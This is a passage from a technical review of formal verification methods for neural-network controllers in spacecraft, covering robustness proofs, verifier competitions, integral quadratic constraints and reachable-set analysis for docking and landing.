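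Tighter versions exist. The Toulouse AI institute ANITI (2024) classes Lipschitz optimisation, like Marabou and mixed-integer programming, as a method that converges to the true optimum but does not scale to larger networks.

| Method | Sound | Complete for ReLU networks | Bound on $\lvert y\rvert$, first box | Bound on $\lvert y\rvert$, second box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Yes | No | 0.4 | 0.3 |
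| Lipschitz constant (product of layers) | Yes | No | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Linear relaxation | Yes | No | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| Relaxation with branch and bound | Yes | Yes, given enough time | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mixed-integer programming, Marabou | Yes | Yes, given enough time | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All of these results assume exact arithmetic, whereas a flight computer rounds its numbers.

### Reaction-wheel faults

The clearest published trial on spacecraft hardware data concerns fault detection. A reaction wheel turns a satellite by spinning up or slowing down, and friction in its bearings can give early warning of a failure. According to AI4Europe's *ULTIMATE*, Thales Alenia Space is exploring whether AI could add this kind of preventive monitoring to the conventional fault detection on board. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*,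 used Marabou to check part of such a system. (They note that a draft aviation standard for machine learning calls local robustness "stability", which has nothing to do with the stability of a control loop.)

The algorithm takes a series of wheel speed and friction torque measurements and classifies the wheel as healthy or as having one of four anomalies, A to D, each with three levels of urgency. It first fits a simple friction model, finds the moments when friction jumps, and sorts the jump sizes into histograms. Fixed thresholds then identify anomalies A and B, while two neural networks identify C and D from the histograms. Each network has a single hidden layer of 10 ReLU neurons.

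Ideally, the team would have proved that a given amount of sensor noise never changes the final answer, but complicated Python code produces the histograms, and no formal tool they knew of could analyse it. Marabou also needs a range for each input, and nobody could calculate the exact set of histograms that a noisy signal might produce.

The limits on each histogram bin were estimated by creating 10 perturbed copies of each time series, computing their histograms and recording the lowest and highest value in each bin. Marabou then checked every histogram within these limits. Using 100 copies would have widened the limits by only about 2% and taken about nine times as long.

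The resulting proof covers the network but not the sensor noise. An eleventh copy could fall outside the limits, and the proof would not apply to it. The limits also include histograms that no signal could produce, because they treat the bins as independent, much as interval propagation treats neurons. A counterexample may therefore be an input that cannot occur in practice.

The team tested six perturbations: Gaussian, uniform and Poisson noise, a slowly growing sensor bias, a change of scale, and missing data. They started at a strength of 0.1% and raised the noise and bias to about 1.8% of the signal's strength (a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels), the scaling to about 10% (20 decibels), and the missing data to half of the measurements.

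On unperturbed validation data, the full algorithm detected every case of anomalies C and D. But with Gaussian noise of only 0.5%, Marabou found that the network could classify one low-urgency C fault as medium urgency when its histogram varied within the limits. Scaling the signal by more than 2% also greatly reduced the share of series proved robust. The networks were more robust to uniform noise than to Gaussian or Poisson noise, and losing data made little difference for most classes.

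Longuet and colleagues plot the proportion of time series proved robust for each class and strength but do not tabulate it. They do not report solver times, but each query had 13 constraints on 60 variables, which they say is well within Marabou's capacity.

Confusing two urgency levels is a smaller problem than missing a fault, so the team repeated the analysis counting only changes between "fault" and "no fault". The University of York calls this kind of check targeted robustness, meaning that it looks for the smallest perturbation that causes one specific change. By this measure, the networks were quite robust to scaling, but under the strongest Poisson noise the risk of missing an anomaly rose as high as 100%.

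### Crater images and landing time series

In the ESA study that City, University of London led, Numalis applied formal analysis to two problems closer to guidance and navigation. It used abstract interpretation, which replaces individual inputs with sets and calculates a set certain to contain every possible result. Interval propagation is the simplest version. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes a similar analyser from the French research institute CEA. PyRAT mostly uses zonotopes, shapes that record how neurons depend on shared inputs and so avoid some of the slack in the two-neuron example.

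The two problems were image classification under different types of noise and interpolation of time series from the simulated Mars landing. The project's crater images came from PANGU, a program that renders planetary surfaces. Zenati calls the verification technique "abstract boundaries" and adds that Numalis used "abstract gradients" to explain the networks' answers, presumably by bounding how strongly each input could affect the output. The summary does not give network sizes, noise levels or the share of cases proved, so it is unclear how well the method worked.

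Numalis also sells an analyser, Saimple, which tracks how a network's robustness to different kinds of noise changes from one training run to the next. Numalis recommends using these figures to choose between designs. The company describes itself as a major contributor to ISO/IEC 24029, a series of standards on assessing the robustness of AI systems (Numalis).

### What current tools can handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, provides the best evidence of what these tools can do. In 2026 it compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in its main track, up from 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each tool ran on a single rented machine, in most cases one with a GPU. The winner, α,β-CROWN, reported a proof or found a counterexample within the time limit for 94% of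 the problems. Almost a third of the problems involved small text classifiers, and without them the figure is 91%.

| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 350 s | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
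| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 (all counterexamples) |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its operations and training as well as its size. The transformers are tiny compared with VGG-16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of one set of 60 problems, even though the developers had trained those networks to be provably robust. The organisers had deliberately included many hard cases, so this success rate is not typical.

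The ACAS Xu result is the most encouraging for spacecraft. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days to solve and others never finished. The comet-landing network from the first section has two more inputs but far fewer parameters, so size should not be an obstacle. However, it uses smooth functions instead of ReLU, and a landing may cover a much wider range of states than the benchmark regions. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, from a joint project between the European aviation safety agency EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, is more cautious, concluding that formal tools need further work on scalability, especially for models with many inputs.

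Verifiers can return incorrect results. The organisers counted 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. These totals include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, but only a false proof would make an unsafe network look safe. Vibecheck, which placed second, had no incorrect results in the main track, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

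A good score also does not establish that a tool's proofs are correct, because the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox got full marks on two sets of problems by sampling the network and searching for extreme outputs, and its developer calls its proofs "high-confidence but unsound". ACT claimed to have proved all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, so its score is not enough to tell whether ACT's proofs are valid. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. A space project would need something similar before relying on a verifier's answer.

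### Sampled points, unrealistic errors and robust mistakes

A robustness radius applies only around a single input point. Covering the whole input space with small boxes quickly becomes impractical. For a lander with seven inputs, dividing each range into ten gives 10 million boxes, and checking them at one second each would take almost four months on one machine.

Longuet and colleagues tried to prove results for larger regions instead. For the network that detects anomaly C, they looked for simple conditions on the histogram that would guarantee a particular answer. They found such conditions for "no C", low urgency and high urgency, but not for medium urgency or for any class of anomaly D. The conditions did not cover 1.3% of the "no C" histograms in their data and 11% of the low-urgency ones, but they covered all of the high-urgency ones.

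The shape of the input region can also be a problem. A box around an image lets each pixel change independently, but a change in lighting affects all pixels together, usually by much more than the box allows. The box can therefore include images that no camera would produce and still exclude realistic changes in lighting. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) used Marabou to check an object classifier of interest to Airbus against changes in brightness and contrast as well as noise. Even realistic kinds of perturbation can be tested only over a very small range. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems about a moving camera, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

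Finally, a network can be robust across a region and still be wrong. MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* covers the case in which the network assigns the same incorrect class to every input in a region. The software can report this only because the user supplies the correct class. A check that only compared each answer with the answer at the centre would pass the network.

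The same thing happens in the one-state loop. For a tolerance of 0.4, the radius is 0.2 at $x_0 = 0.5$, from which the state returns to zero, and 1.3 at $x_0 = 2.1$, from which the state diverges. The second radius is larger because the command there is on its flat section at $-2$. A network that always output $-2$ would have an infinite radius everywhere, but it could not hold the state at zero.

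## Robustness margins for a control loop that contains a network

A proven bound on a network's output does not account for the vehicle that the network steers. Engineers can analyze the two together using robust control theory, which was developed for conventional controllers on imperfectly known vehicles. They bound the network's behavior with simple inequalities, then search for a proof that the loop works for everything those inequalities allow. The results resemble the classical stability margins but can also cover large deviations from the operating point.

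### Splitting the loop and enclosing the neurons

The engineer first redraws the loop as two blocks. One holds everything linear, such as the vehicle's linearised motion and the multiplications by the network's weights. The other holds everything else, including the activation functions (ReLU or tanh), actuator limits, delays and uncertain quantities such as thruster strength. If $x$ is the state of the linear part, $v$ the signals entering the second block and $w$ the signals leaving it, the loop is

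$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Bw, \qquad v = Cx + Dw, \qquad w = \Delta(v).$$

The matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are known. The engineer replaces an exact description of $\Delta$ with inequalities that $v$ and $w$ always satisfy. Anything that follows from these inequalities is also true of the real $\Delta$.

For an activation function, the usual inequality is a sector, a pair of straight lines through the origin that enclose the function's graph. ReLU returns either 0 or $v$, and tanh always lies between 0 and $v$, so both fit between the lines $w = 0$ and $w = v$. This is the sector $[0, 1]$. In general, $w$ lies in the sector $[a, b]$ if

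$$(w - av)(bv - w) \ge 0.$$

The linear relaxations in the previous section also bound ReLU between two lines, but those lines don't have to pass through the origin. The lines that bound a sector meet at the origin, which makes it possible to prove that the state converges there. If the network has biases, the engineer first shifts the coordinates so that the equilibrium is at zero.

A sector narrows if $v$ stays within a known range. For $|v| \le 1$, for example, tanh lies in the sector $[0.76, 1]$. But even a narrow sector admits many functions besides the real one, including functions that change with time. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) acknowledges that such constraints make the analysis conservative.

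### From integral quadratic constraints to a matrix inequality

An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is an inequality on the inputs and outputs of an uncertain or nonlinear block that lets robust-control tools bound its effect. In its simplest form, it is

$$\int_0^T \begin{bmatrix} v \\ w \end{bmatrix}^{\top} M \begin{bmatrix} v \\ w \end{bmatrix} dt \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } T \ge 0.$$

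The matrix $M$ depends on the block. For one neuron in the sector $[0, 1]$ and any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \lambda \\ \lambda & -2\lambda \end{bmatrix},$$

which turns the expression under the integral into $2\lambda w(v - w)$. If a thruster's force may be wrong by up to 5%, $v$ is the commanded force, $w$ is the error, and the expression becomes $\lambda(0.05^2 v^2 - w^2)$. Both expressions are non-negative at every instant. The integral is useful for blocks with memory, such as delays and unmodelled vibrations, because their inequalities may hold only for the accumulated signal. For such blocks, engineers usually filter $v$ and $w$ first.

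After combining the constraints on all the blocks into one $M$, the engineer looks for a positive definite matrix $P$ that satisfies

$$\begin{bmatrix} A^{\top}P + PA & PB \\ B^{\top}P & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} C & D \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix}^{\top} M \begin{bmatrix} C & D \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix} \prec 0.$$

The symbol $\prec 0$ means that multiplying the matrix on both sides by any nonzero vector gives a negative number. With the vector $(x, w)$, the first term becomes the rate of change of the energy-like function $V = x^{\top}Px$, and the second becomes the IQC's integrand. Their sum is negative, but the integral of the second term over time is never negative, so $V$ can never exceed its starting value and the state decays to zero.

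This condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) because the unknowns, $P$ and the factors $\lambda$, appear only linearly. Finding them is therefore a convex problem, which standard solvers handle well. If no solution exists, the loop may still be stable, but the enclosures may be too loose to prove it.

### The one-state loop

Treating the two neurons of the one-state loop from the second section as one block gives

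$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - 2w, \qquad w = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 1.$$

The output $w$ equals $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and stays at $-1$ or $1$ outside that range. For a sector $[a, 1]$ and $P = 1$, the LMI is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 - a\lambda & -2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1+a) \\ -2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(1+a) & -\lambda \end{bmatrix} \prec 0.$$

Over all $x$, the only valid sector of this form is $[0, 1]$. With $a = 0$, the top-left entry is 2, which is positive whatever $\lambda$ is, so the LMI has no solution. The sector $[0, 1]$ includes $w = 0$, a network that does nothing, with which the state would grow without limit.

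If $|x|$ stays below some $r \ge 1$, the ratio $w/x$ is never less than $1/r$, and the sector narrows to $[1/r, 1]$. For $r = 1.5$, choosing $\lambda = 6$ gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} -2 & 3 \\ 3 & -6 \end{bmatrix},$$

which is negative definite because its diagonal entries are negative and its determinant is 3. In general, a solution exists whenever $1/r$ is greater than one half, so the method proves convergence for every $r$ below 2. This matches the true region of attraction, $|x| < 2$.

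The narrower sector is valid only while $|x| \le r$. In this example, a state that starts in that range stays there because $V = x^2$ keeps decreasing. With more state variables, the engineer has to find an ellipsoid $x^{\top}Px \le c$ that fits inside the region where all the sectors hold. That ellipsoid is an inner estimate of the region of attraction, so every trajectory that starts in it converges, but some that start outside it may converge too.

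The exact answer also depended on treating both neurons as one block. Standard practice gives each neuron its own sector. Measured from the equilibrium, the first neuron's gain then lies in $[1/r, 1]$ and that of the second, which opposes it, in $[0, 1 - 1/r]$. The LMI has to cover the case where the first gain is lowest and the second is highest, which leaves a total gain of only $4/r - 2$. This exceeds 1, the minimum for stability, only if $r$ is below 4/3, so even with two neurons, separate sectors lose a third of the region. That case never occurs, because the first gain is lowest at $x = -r$ and the second is highest at $x = r$.

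### Gain bounds and tolerated uncertainty

An engineer can add a disturbance $d$ to the equation for $dx/dt$ and calculate a gain bound, which limits the size of the response relative to the size of the disturbance. The size of a signal here is the square root of the integral of its square. Alternatively, the engineer can include an uncertain block and enlarge it until the LMI no longer has a solution. This gives the largest uncertainty that the loop provably tolerates.

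For the one-state loop, treated again as one block, both results depend on $r$:

| Range of $x$ | Sector | Gain bound, $r/(2-r)$ | Largest disturbance that keeps $x$ in range, $2-r$ | Loss of actuator strength tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x\rvert \le 1$ | $[1, 1]$ | 1 | 1 | less than 50% |
| $\lvert x\rvert \le 1.5$ | $[0.67, 1]$ | 3 | 0.5 | less than 25% |
| $\lvert x\rvert \le 1.9$ | $[0.53, 1]$ | 19 | 0.1 | less than 5% |

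The first row reproduces the classical gain margin of 6 dB. Further out, the loop tolerates less and less. A requirement based on this method therefore needs two numbers, such as "25% actuator loss for all $|x| \le 1.5$". (The disturbance figures assume a healthy actuator, and the actuator figures assume no disturbance.)

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, use the same method to calculate a disk margin, which lets gain and phase vary at once. They point out that a loop can have large gain and phase margins when each is measured separately and still become unstable after a tiny change in both. A symmetric disk of size $\alpha$ covers every gain factor between $(2-\alpha)/(2+\alpha)$ and its inverse. With $\alpha = 2/3$, the gain can halve or double, and the phase can shift by about 37 degrees, which covers the usual margins of 6 dB and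 30 degrees. The engineer can find the largest provable $\alpha$ by bisection.

Their method can also enforce a margin during training. After each step of reinforcement learning, it checks the controller and, if the proof fails, changes the weights to those of a nearby controller that passes. The test case is a simulated flexible rod on a cart. The proof uses the global sector $[0, 1]$, which was useless for the one-state loop. It can work here because these controllers also contain a linear path alongside the neurons, and this path can stabilise the vehicle when the neurons contribute nothing. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) also trains networks for certified robustness, but it uses only constraints that hold at each instant and leaves IQCs to future work.

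### A docking network with 514 neurons

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same arrangement of a linear controller with an added network, for a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another in orbit. The model has four states, two for relative position and two for relative velocity. A conventional linear controller computes a force, and a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. Each of the two thrust channels may be up to 5% too strong or too weak.

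The team calculated an incremental gain, which bounds how far apart two flights with different disturbances can drift. It doesn't require knowing the exact equilibrium, which the network's biases can shift or remove. The full LMI, with a separate factor for every neuron, gave a bound of 1.15. A small-gain test, which replaces the whole network with its Lipschitz constant, gave 1.79 at best. The team's own method summarises the early layers similarly but keeps the last two in detail, and its best bound was 1.23.

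The compromise matters because the full LMI grows with the number of neurons. In separate tests with 50 neurons per layer, a laptop with 16 GB of memory could solve it for 60 layers but not for 80, while versions of the new method handled 5,000 layers. Networks for spacecraft control are usually much smaller, so memory for the neurons is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Looser enclosures are a problem for networks of any size, and researchers are still refining the enclosures. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) derives verified constraints that fit into existing IQC analyses, although the constraints for tanh take more computation.

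The docking result is hard to translate into a mission requirement. The bound combines metres and metres per second in one number, so it does not directly limit the closing speed at contact. The model also assumes unlimited thrust. If thrust were limited, the sector containing the control force would extend down to zero, as in the one-state loop, and a proof for all starting states would be impossible.

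The proof also shows only that undisturbed flights approach each other, not that they settle at the docking port. Wang and colleagues construct a time-varying loop that passes the test but never comes to rest. If one flight settles, the result implies that all the others settle at the same point.

### The last 80 metres of a rocket landing

Deimos and Lund University tried IQCs on a more demanding vehicle, the first stage of the reusable launcher RETALT-1, in one of the three ESA studies from the second section. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Integrated Guidance and Control for a Launcher Landing* (Rosa, Belfo and colleagues, 2023) describes the controller, a network that sets the engine's thrust and steers its nozzle in two directions. It met the landing requirements in 97% of 1,000 simulations with full three-dimensional motion. According to the AI4GNC Consortium, most failures involved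 slightly too much horizontal speed, and the network had never trained with wind.

The IQC study led by Lund analysed a simpler network instead of this one, for a purely vertical landing with no attitude dynamics. It covered starting altitudes of 80 to 100 metres and downward speeds of 10 to 20 m/s, whereas the full simulations began at almost 2,900 metres with a downward speed of about 190 m/s.

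The team proved that, within this range, every trajectory enters a narrow corridor and later passes through an altitude of 22 metres at between 8 and 8.3 m/s. This is a strong result for the simplified model, because the spread in speed shrinks from 10 m/s at the start to 0.3 m/s. The corridor ends there, so the proof does not cover touchdown, and a requirement on landing speed would need another argument for the remaining 22 metres.

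The main obstacle to a three-dimensional proof is the number of state variables. Sectors are tight only over small regions, so the engineer divides the state space into cells and analyses each one. In a small cell, many neurons are always on or always off and need no enclosure. As with the input boxes in the previous section, the number of cells multiplies with each added variable. Ten ranges per variable give 100 cells for altitude and speed, but 10 trillion for the 13 independent variables of the full launcher model (mass, position, velocity, attitude and angular velocity).

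In the slides for the project's final review, the team proposes dividing only a narrow tube around the expected trajectories into cells, which "might scale well enough". The number of cells would depend on the tube's width. A tube 100 cells long and two cells wide in each of the other 12 directions would contain about 410,000 cells, but one ten cells wide would contain 100 trillion. Wind and uncertain starting conditions widen the tube. The team would also have to prove that trajectories stay inside the tube, since the analysis covers nothing outside it.

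When the consortium compared methods early in the project, it favoured IQCs for robustness and verifiability. By the end, it rated their potential as low for now because it had tested only the vertical case and expected difficulty with the full one, but it encouraged further research. It still saw an advantage over random simulation, because an IQC covers a whole set of uncertainties at once, so nobody has to list or sample them.

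### Keeping close to a trusted controller

A descending lander has no equilibrium to converge to. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2023), from City, University of London and ESA, avoids this problem by comparing the neural loop with a second loop that engineers already trust. Both loops start from the same state, so the difference between them begins at zero, and the method bounds how large it can become.

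Let $y$ be the output of the loop with the network $\pi$, and $\hat y$ the output of the reference loop with its controller $\pi^*$. The difference between their commands splits into two parts:

$$\pi(y) - \pi^*(\hat y) = \underbrace{\pi(y) - \pi(\hat y)}_{\text{different states}} + \underbrace{\pi(\hat y) - \pi^*(\hat y)}_{\text{training error}}.$$

The first part equals the network's slope, taken at suitable points between $y$ and $\hat y$, multiplied by $y - \hat y$. The limits on that slope therefore also limit this part. The training error and the uncertainty in the vehicle each receive an IQC. An LMI then gives an upper bound on one of two error measures:

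$$\mathrm{RISE} = \frac{\|y - \hat y\|_2}{\sqrt{\|y\|_2^2 + \|\hat y\|_2^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{SSE} = \frac{\|y - \hat y\|_\infty}{\sqrt{\|y\|_2^2 + \|\hat y\|_2^2}}.$$

The relative integral square error (RISE) measures the deviation accumulated over the whole flight, using $\|\cdot\|_2$, the square root of the integrated square. The supreme square error (SSE) uses the largest deviation at any moment. If $\gamma$ is the proven upper bound on RISE, the accumulated deviation is less than $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the size of the reference output.

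The team first tried the method on a simulated robot arm. The bound on RISE was 5.7%, and the largest values in two simulations were about 4.5% and 5.1%, so the bound was fairly tight.

The second case used the Apollo guidance law on a simulated 600-kilogram Mars lander, starting about 6.2 kilometres above the surface. The team built a linear reference loop that behaves much like the Apollo law and trained a network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons to follow it. The accumulated deviation was at most 9.9%, 19.9% and 15.8% of the reference output for the three position coordinates, and 1.2%, 2.4% and 1.6% for the three velocities.

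These percentages allow large errors in position. If the reference altitude fell steadily from 6,190 metres to zero, a limit of 15.8% would permit a root-mean-square altitude error of about 565 metres. RISE also does not restrict when the error occurs, so a lander could follow the reference closely for most of the flight, then deviate just before touchdown. SSE would be more informative, but the team's software could not calculate it.

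The Mars test was also mild. The only uncertainty in the vehicle was the difference between the real drag and its linear approximation, and drag never exceeded 2% of the engine's maximum thrust. The team took the limits on both the drag term and the training error from plots, so the result is a proof only if the plots included the worst cases. The verifiers from the previous section could prove limits on the training error instead, since the reference controller is a simple formula.

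### When the reference is inadequate

The keep-close method proves that the neural loop resembles the reference, so any fault in the reference carries over to the neural loop. If the reference lander touched down at 3 m/s against a limit of 2 m/s, a network that reproduced its flight exactly would have a RISE and SSE of zero but still violate the requirement. Zenati and colleagues show two simulated descents and report that both stay within the expected bounds, although they label one a failed landing.

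The comparison becomes useful when a separate proof shows that the reference meets the requirement with margin. If the reference lander's speed stays below 1.5 m/s in the final seconds, and the neural loop's speed never differs from it by more than 0.3 m/s, the neural loop touches down at no more than 1.8 m/s, which meets the limit. Conventional tools can provide the 1.5 m/s bound because the reference is linear, but the 0.3 m/s figure has to be a bound on the largest deviation, as in SSE.

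A close match is also not always desirable. A guidance network is meant to produce a new path in response to a gust, but the keep-close method counts that change as an error. The method is better suited to a network that imitates a tracking controller.

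## Reachable sets of the closed loop

A reachable set contains all the states that the closed loop can reach at a given time from a given set of starting states. Unlike the methods in the previous section, reachability analysis requires neither an equilibrium nor a trusted reference controller, so it suits a descending lander. An engineer can check whether any state in the set at touchdown exceeds the speed limit. Since the exact set is usually too hard to compute, tools compute an enclosure, which is a larger set guaranteed to contain it. The main difficulty is keeping the enclosure small enough to prove anything.

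### Forward and backward sets

Most digital controllers read the state at fixed intervals and hold the command constant in between. If $F$ gives the vehicle's state one interval later, the loop is

$$x_{k+1} = F\big(x_k, N_\theta(x_k)\big).$$

Forward reachable sets follow every state in a starting set $X_0$ through this equation. Backward reachable sets begin with a target set $G$ and collect the states that lead into it:

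$$R_0 = X_0, \quad R_{k+1} = \{F(x, N_\theta(x)) : x \in R_k\}; \qquad B_0 = G, \quad B_{k+1} = \{x : F(x, N_\theta(x)) \in B_k\}.$$

If a requirement forbids certain states, the metric is the smallest distance between those states and any forward set. For landing or docking, it is the size of the final set, meaning the range of positions and speeds at arrival. Engineers also quote the longest verified horizon, which is how long the enclosure stays clear of the forbidden states.

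An enclosure makes all three figures pessimistic. The true distance is at least as large as the computed one, and the true landing set is no larger. If the enclosure touches an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the real loop may never reach that state. A backward set computed from a goal must instead be an underestimate, because an overestimate would include states that miss the goal.

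The one-state loop has a convenient discrete form. Advancing it by half a second at its current rate of change gives

$$x^+ = 1.5x - \mathrm{clip}(x),$$

where $\mathrm{clip}$ limits $x$ to the range from $-1$ to $1$. This version also returns to zero only from $|x| < 2$. Working backward from the target $|x| \le 1$, the sets extend to 1.33 after one step, 1.56 after two and 1.70 after three. They approach 2 but never reach it, so each one is a safe estimate of the region of attraction.

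### One step of the calculation

Suppose the state starts somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. A tool advances the set by one step as follows:

1. It encloses the states in a simple shape, here the interval $[0.5, 1.5]$.
2. It bounds the network's commands over that shape, using the methods for output bounds described earlier. Here $\mathrm{clip}(x)$ lies in $[0.5, 1]$.
3. It propagates the dynamics for every combination of state and command. Since $1.5x$ lies in $[0.75, 2.25]$, subtracting the command gives $[-0.25, 1.75]$.
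4. It encloses the result in a shape that the next step can use.

The new interval is 2.0 wide, but the exact set, $[0.25, 1.25]$, is 1.0 wide. As with the earlier two-neuron network, intervals allow combinations that cannot occur, such as a state of 0.5 with a command of 1.

Splitting the starting interval at $x = 1$ tightens the bound on the next state. In the upper half, the command is exactly 1 and the next state lies in $[0.5, 1.25]$. In the lower half, the next state lies in $[-0.25, 1]$. The union of the two is $[-0.25, 1.25]$, which has a width of 1.5.

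Propagating a real vehicle's dynamics means enclosing all solutions of a differential equation. The enclosure must also cover the time between samples, because a lander could exceed a limit and return within it before the next sample.

### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

Each step starts from the previous enclosure, so the excess accumulates. In the one-state loop, bounding the clip function between two parallel lines limits this growth. For $x$ between 0.5 and 1.5, $\mathrm{clip}(x)$ lies between $0.5x + 0.25$ and $0.5x + 0.5$. The next state therefore lies between $x - 0.5$ and $x - 0.25$, and so within $[0, 1.25]$. The table repeats both calculations without splitting.

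| Step | Exact set | Intervals | Parallel lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $[0.25, 1.25]$ | $[-0.25, 1.75]$ | $[0, 1.25]$ |
| 2 | $[0.13, 0.88]$ | $[-1.38, 2.88]$ | $[-0.20, 0.88]$ |
| 3 | $[0.06, 0.44]$ | $[-3.06, 5.31]$ | $[-0.10, 0.44]$ |

If every state above 2 is unsafe, the verified horizon is one step with intervals. It is unlimited with the parallel lines, because their enclosure halves at every step from the third onward.

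Splitting the starting set does little to offset the growth of the intervals. Near zero, the true set halves in width at every step, while the interval becomes 2.5 times as wide. After ten steps, the interval would be about 9,500 times as wide as at the start. Halving the starting width delays this growth by less than one step.

With several variables, boxes have a second weakness, which is that they grow when the set they enclose rotates. A square that turns by 45 degrees needs an upright box with sides about 1.4 times as long. If each turn is applied to the previous box, then after eight turns the real square is back where it started, but the sides of the box are 16 times as long.

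A zonotope avoids this by storing a centre $c$ and a list of directions $g_i$:

$$\{\,c + \xi_1 g_1 + \dots + \xi_p g_p : -1 \le \xi_i \le 1\,\}.$$

Rotating or stretching a zonotope only requires rotating or stretching its generator vectors, so linear motion adds no overestimation. Nonlinear parts of the system, including neurons that may be on or off, add new vectors. As the number of vectors grows, tools eventually merge some of them, which enlarges the set.

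A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. The interval is essential because the polynomial alone is only an approximation. Taylor models can follow sets that bend, which zonotopes cannot. With many variables, the polynomial requires a lot of computation, since a complete third-order polynomial in 12 variables has 455 terms.

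Current tools mix these shapes. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools from an annual competition for verifying control loops with neural networks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the vehicle, while CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with linear relaxation. immrax uses intervals and polytopes (shapes bounded by flat faces).

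### The docking benchmark

In the competition's spacecraft problem, a 12-kilogram "deputy" approaches a passive "chief" in orbit. The coordinates move with the chief, with $x$ pointing away from the Earth and $y$ along the orbit. For small separations, the motion follows the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations:

$$\ddot x = 3n^2 x + 2n\dot y + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot y = -2n\dot x + \frac{F_y}{m}.$$

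Here $F_x$ and $F_y$ are the thrust components, $m$ is the deputy's mass and $n = 0.001027$ radians per second is the orbital rate, which corresponds to an orbit of about 102 minutes. The network's thrust commands pass through a tanh that keeps them bounded. To protect both vehicles, the speed limit falls with distance:

$$v \le 0.2 + 2nd,$$

where $v$ is the deputy's speed relative to the chief in metres per second and $d$ is the distance between them in metres. This allows about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres and 0.2 m/s at contact.

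Competition entrants need only determine whether the deputy obeys the speed limit for 40 seconds. The deputy starts with $x$ and $y$ each between 70 and 106 metres and each velocity component between $-0.28$ and 0.28 m/s. Even at the speed limit, it would cover only about 20 metres, so a proof for the full 40 seconds would leave most of the approach unverified.

### Failed attempts to prove arrival

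In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that the deputy always reaches the chief without breaking the speed limit. They defined arrival as entering a square with sides of 0.7 metres. To make the problem easier, they trained a network with only two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons, from starting positions within 5 metres instead of 150. None of their reachability methods produced a guarantee.

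They first tried to build a forward tube, a sequence of sets in which each set contains everything reachable from the one before. If a set in the sequence fits inside the docking square, every trajectory arrives. The team could not find such a sequence. Proving arrival is harder than proving avoidance in this respect, because the whole enclosure, including any unreachable states it contains, has to fit inside a small target.

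A backward tube starts from the docking square and adds earlier sets, each containing only states that move into the next set. The team had trouble making these earlier sets large enough.

They also tried a grid method, dividing a region of positions up to 10 metres and velocities up to 1.6 m/s in each direction into cells. They drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could reach the second in one step, and used Marabou to check the arrows. If the resulting graph has no cycles and no path out of the region, the spacecraft cannot circle forever or leave it.

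Even a correct controller can produce cycles in such a graph. In the one-state loop, the cell $[1, 1.5]$ has an arrow to itself because a state of 1.5 moves to 1.25. The graph therefore allows the state to stay in the cell forever, although every real trajectory leaves within two steps. Mandal and colleagues ruled out self-loops in two ways. A spacecraft cannot stay in a cell forever if one of its velocity components never changes sign there. For cells where the sign could change, they made the velocity range so narrow that the spacecraft leaves it in one step.

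Longer cycles remained, and the team found more as it refined the grid. Every cell also had a path out of the region. In one example, the path moves toward the chief through three cells, then jumps to a cell with the opposite velocity in $y$ and drifts away. Each arrow on such a path is valid for some state in the cell where it starts, but a state that arrives in that cell may not be one that can follow the arrow.

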